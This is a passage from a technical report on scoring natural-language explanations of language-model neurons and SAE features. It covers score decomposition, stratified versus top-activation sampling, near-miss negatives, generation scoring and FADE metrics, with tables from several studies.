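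- $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the simulated activations.
- $r_w$ is the correlation between true and simulated activations after subtracting each passage's own average from both. It measures how well the simulator picks out active tokens within passages.
- $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and simulated passage averages, with each passage weighted by its length. It measures how well the simulator tells strong passages from weak ones.

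The formula comes from splitting each token's distance from the overall average into two pieces, $(a_{kt}-\bar a_k)+(\bar a_k-\bar a)$. The first pieces add up to zero within every passage, so when the true distances are multiplied by the simulated ones and summed over all tokens, the products that mix the two kinds of piece cancel. This leaves a within-passage sum and a between-passage sum. Dividing both by the total spread of the two sets of activations gives the formula's two terms.

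The four-token passage that scored 0.58 earlier had true activations 0, 0, 8, 0 and predictions 0, 4, 4, 0. If we add a second four-token passage on which the neuron is inactive and the simulator predicts zero throughout, the score rises to 0.65, although the simulator is no better at finding the active token. Here $\eta^2 = 1/7$, $\hat\eta^2 = 1/3$, $r_w = 0.58$ and $r_b = 1$. Two thirds of the score comes from variation within passages and one third from variation between them.

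Other predictions for the same two passages divide differently (the figures are rounded):

| Predictions, first passage | Predictions, second passage | Within passages | Between passages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The simulators in the first two rows get the same score for different abilities. One identifies the active passage but only narrows the activation down to two tokens, while the other finds the right token but also predicts activation in the inactive passage. The simulator in the third row doesn't distinguish between tokens within a passage, yet it scores 0.38, which is $\eta$. This is the highest possible score for a prediction that is constant within each passage, and predicting each passage's true average always achieves it.

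Chen applied this to 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, using the original explanations, top-and-random passages and GPT-4 simulations, and later ran other simulators on the same neurons. GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160 on average. A predictor given only each passage's mean activation would have scored 0.288. A cruder rule uses the order of the released files, which list the five top-activating passages first, and predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. It scored 0.227 and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

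Neither rule can be compared fairly with GPT-4, because both depend on information about the true activations, and GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages. Chen also thought of the file-order rule after looking at the data. But the rules show how high a score someone can get without locating a single active token. They also show how low the typical score was, since a correlation of 0.288 accounts for only about 8% of the variance.

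Most of GPT-4's score of 0.160 seems to have come from picking out tokens within passages, not from telling passages apart. Its $r_w$ averaged 0.143, its $r_b$ 0.270 and its $\hat\eta$ 0.296. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.13 from within passages and 0.02 from between them. This is a rough estimate, because the average of a product isn't the product of the averages, but the total is close to the real score. GPT-4 picked out tokens poorly, and it fell below 0.288 because it was also poor at telling which passages were the strong ones.

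Chen thinks an explanation deserves credit for telling passages apart when it correctly names the contexts of the top passages. For a neuron that is active throughout legal contracts, an explanation mostly needs to identify contracts. But you can't tell from a single pooled score how much of the credit comes from telling passages apart, so Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the score beside it.

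Telling passages apart can add at most $\eta$ to a score, so for a neuron with the average $\eta$ of 0.288, at least 0.51 of a score of 0.8 must come from finding the right tokens within passages. Neurons in the high-scoring group may well have a larger $\eta$ than average, but their explanations probably still locate the active tokens in the passages that OpenAI scored. If so, many of the errors that Huang and colleagues found would come from text outside those ten passages.

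## Choosing the activating examples: the strongest or the whole range

The passages used to score an explanation can be those that activate the feature most strongly or a sample from the whole range of activations. The passages shown to the explainer can be chosen in the same two ways. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which choice leads to better explanations, probably in large part because they tested the explanations on different parts of the range.

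### Drawing a stratified sample

A stratified sample contains equal numbers of activating passages from each band of activation strength. The usual way to draw one has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the subject model, cut it into passages and record the feature's highest activation in each.
2. Set aside the passages where that number is zero.
3. Sort the rest by strength and cut the list into ten parts of equal length.
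4. Draw the same number of passages at random from each part, leaving out any that the explainer will see.

Paulo and colleagues used this design to compare ways of writing explanations for more than 500 features. They used ten passages from each tenth and 100 inactive passages.

Rare features can make the third and fourth steps impossible. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 131,000 features, about 30% of the features in each layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. Their explainer needed 40 passages and the test another 100, so a feature active in fewer than 140 passages doesn't have enough for both. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 15% of features fired fewer than 200 times, and 1% never fired. An average over stratified scores may therefore leave out the rarest features, so it should come with a count of those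 dropped.

The word "band" is also ambiguous. In the design above, every band holds the same number of passages, so the sample has the same make-up, on average, as a plain random draw from the activating passages. Stratifying only removes some of the random variation. For example, the invented "stop" feature that also fires weakly on cooking instructions might have an activation of 10 on 1,000 "stop" passages and 1 on 9,000 cooking passages. Drawing ten passages from each tenth always gives exactly 10 with "stop" and 90 about cooking. A plain random draw of 100 also averages 10 with "stop", but the number usually falls between 4 and 16.

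If the researcher instead cuts the activation scale in half, 0 to 5 and 5 to 10, and draws 50 passages from each band, half of the sample will contain "stop". This gives strong activations five times the weight. Bands of equal width are useful for seeing how a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* uses eight of them to chart image neurons, with far fewer images in the top bands than in the bottom ones. A researcher who wants to estimate how well an explanation covers the feature's activity as it occurs in text should use bands that hold equal numbers of passages.

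### What the explainer writes from each kind of example

Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, the strongest passages, random activating passages or a stratified sample, and scored the resulting explanations on the stratified test. Besides fuzzing and detection, they used an embedding score. For this score, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the score is the AUC obtained by ranking the passages by their similarity to the explanation. These are the medians, with the range of the middle half of features in brackets:

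| Score | Explained from the strongest passages | Explained from random activating passages | Explained from a stratified sample | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.64–0.83) | 0.76 (0.68–0.86) | 0.77 (0.69–0.87) | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) |
| Detection | 0.72 (0.62–0.82) | 0.74 (0.62–0.84) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Embedding | 0.70 (0.58–0.80) | 0.66 (0.56–0.78) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.51 (0.44–0.57) |

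Random and stratified passages gave nearly the same results, as expected, since the two kinds of sample have the same average make-up. Both scored higher than the strongest passages on fuzzing and detection. Paulo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the median rose by only 0.02 to 0.04, while scores for the middle half of features span about 0.2. The strongest passages did better on the embedding score, possibly because a short description of a single topic is easier to match by overall similarity than one that lists several things.

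The explanations differed more in the kind of mistake they made than in accuracy. Those written from the strongest passages were better at rejecting text on which the feature was inactive, but they covered fewer of the activating passages. Paulo and colleagues report accuracy by tenth only in plots, which show it falling towards the weakest tenths for every type of explanation, and falling faster for those written from the strongest passages. Sampling more broadly sometimes made explanations worse on the strongest passages. Because a balanced score averages coverage and specificity, a loss in one cancels out much of the gain in the other.

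In earlier experiments on GPT-2 features, EleutherAI also tried giving the explainer passages chosen at random from the 200 that activated each feature most strongly. The explanations were still narrow and missed the feature's behavior at lower activations.

### The buffer feature and the food feature

The medians don't show how much results vary between features, and Paulo and colleagues describe two examples. When the explainer saw only the strongest passages, it described the first feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another, in settings such as chemistry or data processing. When it saw passages from across the whole range, its description covered buffers, zones and cushions but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The explanation from the whole range scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while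 the explanation from the strongest passages scored 0.80 and 0.74.

If the narrower explanation rejected nearly all of the inactive passages, a detection score of 0.74 means it covered only about half of the activating ones. The strongest passages contained too little of the "buff" and "Buffy" text. The feature may respond to the first four letters, which those words share with "buffer", although neither explanation mentions spelling.

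For the second feature, the strongest passages produced the better explanation instead. From these, the explainer described food and events involving food, often with a mention of leftovers, and this explanation scored 0.89 on both tests. From random activating passages, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and "words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, hardly better than a random explanation.

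Most of the food feature's weaker passages must have fitted the food explanation too, so the weak activations were not just noise that confused the explainer. A detection score of 0.89 on an even split requires a coverage of at least 78%, even if the explanation rejected every inactive passage, and the test drew equally from all ten tenths. The explainer failed to find the pattern without the clearest examples, even though it was present across most of the range. So the strongest passages can help the explainer even when the goal is to describe the whole range.

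### Why a test on the strongest examples favors them

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion from Paulo and colleagues. They studied neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes images and text together. For each neuron they ranked 23,000 image-text pairs by activation and had GPT-4o write two explanations. One used the pairs ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and the other used five random pairs. They then calculated simulation scores on the pairs ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19:

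| Type of neuron | Explained from top pairs | Explained from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to images | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Responds to text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Responds to both | 0.235 | 0.175 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that top pairs produce more accurate explanations. This is true for the top 20 pairs, but every pair in the test was only two ranks away from one the explainer had seen. The experiment can't show which explanation would do better on the other 22,980 pairs.

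The invented feature shows how far the choice of test can go. An explainer that sees five top passages will write "stop after don't or won't". If it sees five random activating passages, there is a 59% chance that all of them are about cooking, and then it will write "cooking instructions". Suppose that neither explanation fits any of the inactive passages, so both have a specificity of 100%. Their balanced accuracies are:

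| Activating passages in the test | "Stop after don't or won't" | "Cooking instructions" |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 strongest | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 50 from each half of the activation scale | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ten from each tenth of the passages | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Each explanation wins on the kind of passage it came from, and nothing about the feature or the explanations changes between the rows. In general, if a share $w_j$ of the test's activating passages comes from band $j$, and the explanation covers a share $r_j$ of the passages in that band, its coverage is

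$$r = \sum_j w_j\, r_j$$

The researcher sets the weights $w_j$ by choosing the test examples. A top-only test puts all the weight on the highest band, where an explanation written from the strongest passages has its best $r_j$. EleutherAI explains its own results the same way, saying that the score should rise when the explainer's examples and the test examples have matching distributions.

This probably accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies, but they differ in other ways. Paulo and colleagues worked with SAE features and mainly used yes-or-no tests, while Xu and colleagues worked with neurons and used correlation. Paulo and colleagues also drew their random examples from passages on which the feature was active, whereas Xu and colleagues drew theirs from all 23,000 pairs, including any on which the neuron barely responded. Some of Xu and colleagues' explanations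 from random pairs may have been poor because the explainer had almost no activity to describe. A cleaner comparison would use explanations written in both ways for the same neurons, with each scored on both kinds of test.

An explanation can score well even when the examples used to write it and to test it are chosen differently. The food explanation was written from the strongest passages but won on a test of the whole range, because it described something that the weaker passages shared. An explanation written from the strongest passages does badly on the rest of the range only to the extent that the feature's meaning changes with strength.

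### What weak activations mean

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found that the descriptions of four SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, fitted all the strongest activating texts well, but the fit got worse as activation fell. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well each description fitted about 1,000 activating texts, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They call this measure specificity, but it corresponds to coverage in this report because every rated text activated the feature. They chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the strong activations of a typical feature may fit its description less well.

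Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the decline, and the reasons have different consequences for scoring:

- The model may use activation strength to express how confident it is that a concept is present, or how central an example is. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. An explanation that leaves these out is incomplete.
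- The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or features whose directions overlap may interfere with one another. Weak activations would then be partly noise, which an explanation can fairly omit.
- The description may be slightly wrong in a way that only shows up at low strength. The lower score is then deserved.

Other features show a similar mix. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose highest activations relate to nuclear weapons and whose lower ones seem to relate to international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations include other spacecraft, some unrelated text, and the word "enterprise" where it refers to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise rather than the shuttle. A broader explanation could cover the conflict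 passages, but it would be harder to find one that covers the shuttle feature's weak activations without covering much else.

Some weak activations look like noise because the test for the feature's pattern is too narrow. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a feature that fires when "board" is likely to come next because the text is repeating an earlier sequence. A simple rule for detecting such repetition matched the strong activations but missed many weaker ones. When the researchers read the misses in the middle of the range, they found looser repetitions. They suggest that other misses may come from the model and SAE. The SAE had only about 16,000 features for a model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, so some concepts may have had no feature of their own and may have appeared as faint activity in several others. The rest may come from superposition,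 which would cause some weak interference by default.

The case for ignoring weak activations rests partly on the fact that an SAE feature's activation depends on how closely the model's internal state matches the feature's direction. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) points out that small activations tend to come with a poor match, so the feature has probably not detected anything, and recommends a minimum activation when evaluating features. Templeton and colleagues found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve the fit at the weak end without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. If the SAE can reconstruct the model's internal state nearly as well without weak activations, an explanation probably doesn't need to account for them.

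### How much of the effect comes from the top

Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured how much impact the largest ones have, using ResNet-50, an image classifier. Oikarinen and Weng, who wrote it, set one neuron at a time to zero, recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image, and averaged the two changes. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the neuron and added up the size of the effect, ignoring its sign. The last column divides each share of the effect by the share of images:

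| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 8.6 |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% | 7.6 |
| Top 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 |
| Top 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 |
| Top 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 |

There is some support here both for using the strongest examples and for sampling the whole range. Each of the 100 strongest images matters about eight times as much as an average one, but together they account for only 1.5% of what the neuron does. The effect is more concentrated in later layers. The top 10% of images account for 12% of the effect in the first layer and 39% in the last group of layers, compared with the 10% that an even spread would give.

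Some of the effect outside the top activations also has a different meaning. One neuron near the end of the network responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, so methods that use only the most strongly activating images describe the snow but not the dogs. Another neuron responds to birds at all activation levels but to different types at different levels, so a slightly broader description would be enough.

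These percentages don't carry over to SAE features. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing where it is already zero, so if a feature is active on 0.1% of passages, those passages account for its entire effect. The importance of the strongest passages depends on how that effect is divided among the activating passages. In the cooking example, 1,000 passages have an activation of 10 and 9,000 have an activation of 1. If each passage's effect is proportional to its activation, the strong passages account for 53% of the total effect. If the effect grows with the square of the activation, they account for 92%. The image results are a good reason not to assume that only the top passages matter, but they can't establish how much the weaker passages matter for a sparse feature.

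### When to use each

The examples used to test an explanation should depend on how someone will use it. The most strongly activating passages are enough for labeling what a feature responds to most, such as when browsing a large collection of features, or if the user will act only on high activations. The score then estimates how well the explanation covers the strongest activations and shouldn't be read as more than that. Some recent work still uses this kind of sample. For example, van der Ben and colleagues calculated detection scores on top-activating passages and random inactive ones.

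If any activation will count as a sign that the concept is present, as in a simple detector, the test has to include examples from the whole range of activations. Comparing SAEs also requires the whole range, because one SAE's features may have much noisier weak activations than another's, and a test on only the strongest passages would hide the difference.

A researcher who believes that the weakest activations are noise can set a minimum activation and stratify the passages above it. The researcher should fix this minimum before seeing the scores. It is safer to leave the passages below it out of both the activating and inactive groups, because counting them as inactive would penalize an explanation that correctly mentions the cooking instructions.

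A mix seems the most sensible default for the explainer, because the buffer feature needed the whole range and the food feature needed its clearest examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations to generate the explanation. It then scores the explanation on up to 50 activating examples from across the quarters, taken from separate articles, and 50 random inactive ones. The explainer sees the clearest examples of the pattern, but an explanation that fits only those examples still loses points in scoring.

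A yes-or-no test scores a faint response to another bridge the same as a strong response to the Golden Gate. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by dividing inputs into low, medium and high activation and asking a model to put them in order using the explanation. An answer is correct only if the whole order is right. This works well for features that respond weakly to related ideas, since a model can use the explanation "the Golden Gate Bridge" to rank the bridge above other landmarks. It works less well for the cooking example, because "stop after don't or won't" gives the model no reason to rank a recipe above any other text without "stop".

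With yes-or-no tests, the simplest remedy is to report coverage for each band beside the overall score. With ten passages per band, the figures will be rough, since one passage changes a band's coverage by ten percentage points, but a steady fall from the top band to the bottom will still be visible. Readers can also combine the bands using their own weights, or ignore the lower bands if they care only about strong activations.

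## Choosing the non-activating examples: random or near-miss

Random inactive passages seldom reveal that an explanation is too broad. In the invented corpus, there is a 64% chance that none of 50 such passages contains "stop", and if one does, the balanced accuracy of the explanation "the word stop" falls by only 0.01. A researcher would need about 330 random passages for a 95% chance of including at least one counterexample. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision".

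The alternative is to use near-miss negatives, which closely resemble the activating passages. For the "stop" feature, these are inactive passages that contain "stop". The average balanced accuracies would be:

| Inactive passages in the test | "English text" | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| 25 random and 25 with "stop" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
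| 50 with "stop" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The narrow explanation scores higher than the broad one once near misses make up about 39% of the inactive passages. But when all the inactive passages are near misses, "the word stop" scores no better than "English text", although it is far more informative. It is therefore better to add near misses to random passages than to replace the random passages with them.

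### Passages where a similar feature fires

Near misses can come from the SAE itself, because features with similar directions often have related meanings. EleutherAI measured similarity by the cosine between directions and took counterexamples from passages where a neighboring feature fires. For example, if the "stop" feature had a neighbor for bus stops, that neighbor's passages would test whether an explanation distinguishes the two features.

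Similar features often fire together. In "don't stop at the bus stop", both features could be active, and a researcher who counted the passage as negative would penalize a correct answer. EleutherAI put its results with neighbors in an appendix because its method did not fully account for this. Requiring the explained feature to be inactive prevents the mislabeling, but if two features nearly always fire together, few passages will remain, and those may be unusual.

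Passages from neighboring features can also reveal a fault in the SAE that looks like a fault in the explanation. *DECODE* (2026) describes one feature that seemed to fire on every word beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", and another that fires only on "state". The explanation "words beginning with 'sta'" would fail on passages from the second feature, and the only correction would be an arbitrary exception for "state". The problem became apparent only when a reviewer compared the two features.

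### Passages with similar meaning or weak activation

Researchers can also choose inactive passages that are close in meaning to the activating ones. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) joins a feature's activating examples into one string and embeds it as a vector with a small model. It also embeds each window of text in the corpus and uses the inactive windows with the most similar vectors as negatives. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, also select negatives by similarity and report that these falsify explanations, which tend to be too broad, more effectively.

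Choosing non-activating passages that are close in meaning to the activating examples tests whether an explanation identifies more than a general topic, but similarity of meaning may miss the relevant resemblance. Passages close in meaning to "don't stop" may be about perseverance and not contain "stop" at all, in which case the explanation "the word stop" would pass easily. Joining the activating examples also blends a feature's meanings, so if a feature fires on both "stop" and cooking instructions, the nearest passages might not closely resemble either.

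EleutherAI suggests choosing non-activating passages by comparing them with the explanation instead. This would find passages that the explanation seems to fit, and an overly broad explanation should fail on them. However, two explanations of the same feature would then be scored on different passages.

Weak activation is a less reliable sign that a passage resembles the activating ones. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 20 activating passages, 10 with zero activation, and 10 on which the feature responded too weakly to pass the SAE's threshold. The paper calls the last group near misses, but explanations written from ordinary text still ruled out 91% of the two inactive groups combined. Even if every mistake was on a weakly activating passage, the explanations would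 have ruled out 82% of that group.

Explanations borrowed from other features did slightly better and excluded 94% of the inactive passages, but they fitted only 7% of the activating ones. High specificity on this test was therefore no evidence that an explanation was right. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conclude that their scores differed mainly because of coverage.

### Edited passages and wrongly marked tokens

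Editing an activating passage gives more control over what the test isolates. For future work, EleutherAI proposed replacing the activating token with a synonym on which the feature is inactive, or replacing the context around it. If a feature fires on "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", changing the phrase to "don't quit" would show that the explanation "encouragement to continue" is too broad, and changing it to "they stop" would show the same for "the word stop".

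The researcher has to run each edited passage through the subject model, because the feature may still be active on it. The edit may also produce text that nobody would write, and a feature's response to such text may be a poor guide to how it behaves normally. A model can instead write near misses from scratch, which avoids awkward substitutions, but EleutherAI warns that models are not good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept.

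Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, use related methods to test features that appear to represent reasoning. They insert tokens into text and use a language model to help find counterexamples. They are concerned that such features may respond to cues that usually accompany reasoning, and ordinary passages can't be used to separate the cues from the reasoning if the two nearly always occur together.

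Fuzzing creates negatives by marking the wrong tokens in an activating passage, leaving the words unchanged. This tests whether an explanation identifies the right tokens or only the right topic. It does little to expose an explanation like "the word stop", because a randomly marked token is unlikely to be another "stop" on which the neuron is inactive. In EleutherAI's first experiments, the scorer was very bad at recognizing the wrongly marked passages. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, which was worrying because the wrong tokens were chosen at random, not to be confusing. A low fuzzing score can therefore reflect a weak scorer. The score can also be too high if the marks give the answer away.

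### The same explanations against random and hard passages

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured how much the choice of inactive passages matters by testing each explanation twice, once with random inactive passages and once with up to 50 hard ones, on which a different feature with a similar direction fired. For each SAE, it used the 100 features whose removal damaged the subject model most and 100 active features drawn at random. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B each wrote explanations, which the other model scored.

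The scorer's confidence in each passage was the log odds it gave to "Yes" over "No". With confidences $s_i$ on the $n_+$ activating passages and $s_j$ on the $n_-$ inactive ones, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the same measure as the AUC described earlier. The curve plots coverage against the false-positive rate as the cut-off for "yes" changes, so the area does not depend on any one cut-off. With 50 passages of each kind, there are 2,500 pairs of one activating and one non-activating passage, and an AUROC of 0.68 means the scorer put about 1,700 of them in the right order.

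In the tables below, the first number in each cell is for a standard SAE. The second is for a "bypass" SAE, trained after removing the single direction along which the model's activity varies most. These are the results for the randomly drawn features:

| Subject model | Qwen explains, random passages | Qwen explains, hard passages | Mistral explains, random passages | Mistral explains, hard passages |
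|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 / 0.757 | 0.677 / 0.679 | 0.714 / 0.720 | 0.672 / 0.648 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 / 0.737 | 0.641 / 0.657 | 0.704 / 0.704 | 0.638 / 0.661 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 / 0.755 | 0.668 / 0.646 | 0.734 / 0.755 | 0.665 / 0.663 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 / 0.799 | 0.700 / 0.694 | 0.791 / 0.766 | 0.713 / 0.684 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 / 0.818 | 0.670 / 0.705 | 0.764 / 0.779 | 0.673 / 0.700 |
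| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 / 0.805 | 0.675 / 0.665 | 0.783 / 0.772 | 0.691 / 0.689 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 / 0.806 | 0.708 / 0.695 | 0.786 / 0.757 | 0.705 / 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 / 0.801 | 0.675 / 0.680 | 0.777 / 0.746 | 0.675 / 0.666 |

Every score is 0.04 to 0.16 lower on the hard passages. For standard SAEs, the average falls from 0.79 to 0.68 when Qwen writes the explanations and from 0.76 to 0.68 when Mistral does. An explanation as broad as "the word stop" would fall to about 0.5 if every hard passage contained the word, so these explanations still partly separate a feature from its neighbors. The subject models' scores are also closer together on the hard passages. With Qwen's explanations, GPT-2's standard SAE rises from seventh place to third, although several of the scores around it are within 0.01.

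The features whose removal did the most damage gave these results:

| Subject model | Qwen explains, random passages | Qwen explains, hard passages | Mistral explains, random passages | Mistral explains, hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.411 / 0.633 | 0.665 / 0.715 | 0.629 / 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.566 / 0.737 | 0.539 / 0.618 | 0.626 / 0.708 | 0.589 / 0.615 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.732 | 0.475 / 0.621 | 0.669 / 0.743 | 0.554 / 0.631 |
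| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 / 0.757 | 0.527 / 0.636 | 0.645 / 0.737 | 0.594 / 0.608 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.509 / 0.629 | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.625 / 0.621 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.780 / 0.599 | 0.831 / 0.733 | 0.779 / 0.581 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.760 | 0.679 / 0.623 | 0.789 / 0.751 | 0.684 / 0.629 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 / 0.768 | 0.620 / 0.602 | 0.728 / 0.757 | 0.626 / 0.629 |

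The choice of non-activating passages can change which SAE looks better. When Mistral wrote the explanations, GPT-2's bypass features scored 0.05 higher than the standard ones on random passages but 0.01 lower on hard ones. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the bypass features' lead of 0.11 on random passages disappeared on hard ones. When Qwen wrote the explanations, both leads were smaller on hard passages but still large. The evidence that bypass features are easier to explain in these models is therefore weaker when the explanations must also distinguish neighboring features.

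### Generation scoring

Generation scoring avoids searching for counterexamples by using the explanation as a prompt. A model writes texts that should activate the feature, the researcher runs them through the subject model, and the score is the number that activate the feature. Huang and colleagues used the same idea in their 2023 test to measure precision. EleutherAI tested 300 explanations of features in a GPT-2 SAE, with ten texts for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the texts activated the feature.

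If the generator used "stop" in the same variety of ways as the invented corpus, about one in ten texts written from the explanation "the word stop" would activate the feature, compared with all ten written from "stop after don't". The method would then efficiently show that the first explanation is too broad. But a generator tends to favor some phrasings, and if it writes "don't stop" every time, the broad explanation also gets a perfect score. The narrow explanation gets a perfect score in both cases, because no text tests whether it misses "won't stop".

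*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example where testing an explanation on generated texts did show that it was vague. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their explanations, described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from this description did not activate it at all. Texts written from a narrower explanation, which named the Dart programming language and some of its objects, activated the feature strongly. For another feature, the explanation "third-person singular verbs" failed because the real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles.

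Text generated from an explanation may fail to activate the feature because the explanation omits necessary context, the generator doesn't follow it well, or the feature responds inconsistently to the kind of text that activates it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests for the last cause by having a model write texts similar to the activating examples without using an explanation. If the feature stays inactive on those too, a better explanation may not help.

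### Separating kinds of failure with FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine generated and natural text to find out why a description fails. They use four measures:

- **Clarity:** A model writes texts from the description, and the experimenter compares the feature's activations on them with those on random natural texts. The score is $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the chance that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one. If ties count as half, $P$ is an AUROC.
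- **Responsiveness:** A model rates natural texts, drawn from the highest activations and from lower percentiles, as 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the described concept. After discarding the ambiguous 1s, the experimenter applies the same formula to the texts rated 2 and 0.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings to measure whether strong activations occur only on texts that express the concept. The score is average precision, $\sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$, where $r_j$ and $p_j$ are the recall and precision at each possible activation cut-off.
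- **Faithfulness:** The experimenter multiplies the feature's activation by various factors while the subject model writes. If $R_0$ is the share of texts expressing the concept with the feature set to zero and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is $(R_{\max} - R_0)/(1 - R_0)$, or zero if this is negative.

Puri and colleagues treat the activation as a prediction of the concept, so the precision in purity is the share of strongly activating texts that fit the description. This differs from the precision defined earlier and resembles coverage of the strong activations.

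With ties counted as half, "the word stop" would have a clarity of about 0.10 if the writing model used the word in the same ways as the corpus, and "stop after don't" would have a clarity of about 1. The broader explanation could still score high on responsiveness and purity, since few of the rated texts would contain a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature. Puri and colleagues found this pattern in a real feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Its description was just "belt", so clarity was low while responsiveness and purity were high.

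Other combinations of scores suggest other faults. One description captured a feature's main concept but had low purity because the feature also responded to unrelated things. A feature that responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words had low clarity and low purity. A description that was much too broad had low responsiveness and low purity.

Puri and colleagues scored about 1,000 features or neurons from one layer in each condition. These are the averages for Gemma-2-2B, comparing descriptions written with their own method and Neuronpedia's descriptions:

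| Unit and description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their method | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, their method | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, their method | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

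SAE features had higher purity than neurons, as expected if each feature has fewer meanings, but lower clarity. Some features had descriptions that were close to the right concept but too imprecise to produce activating text. The larger SAE did worse on every measure, with the largest drop in clarity. Puri and colleagues think larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

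Puri and colleagues also took published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the 10% with the highest simulation scores. This group had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the full sample, and lower purity, so selecting for simulation scores did not remove the neurons with several meanings. On faithfulness, which is a separate measure, descriptions based on the words that a feature promotes in the model's output scored highest, at 0.29 compared with 0.21 for Puri and colleagues' own method, but they had the lowest clarity.

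Purity needs careful interpretation because it depends on which texts the experimenter draws. Van der Ben and colleagues attributed 67% of the variance in purity in one model and 62% in another to the random draw.

### How often the near misses occur

A score on near misses does not measure how often the explanation would be wrong in ordinary text. The score also depends on how closely the near misses resemble the activating passages, so two scores on "hard negatives" are not comparable if researchers found the negatives in different ways.

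If near misses make up a share $q$ of all inactive passages, and the explanation correctly rejects a share $S_n$ of them and $S_o$ of the others, its overall specificity is

$$S = q\,S_n + (1-q)\,S_o$$

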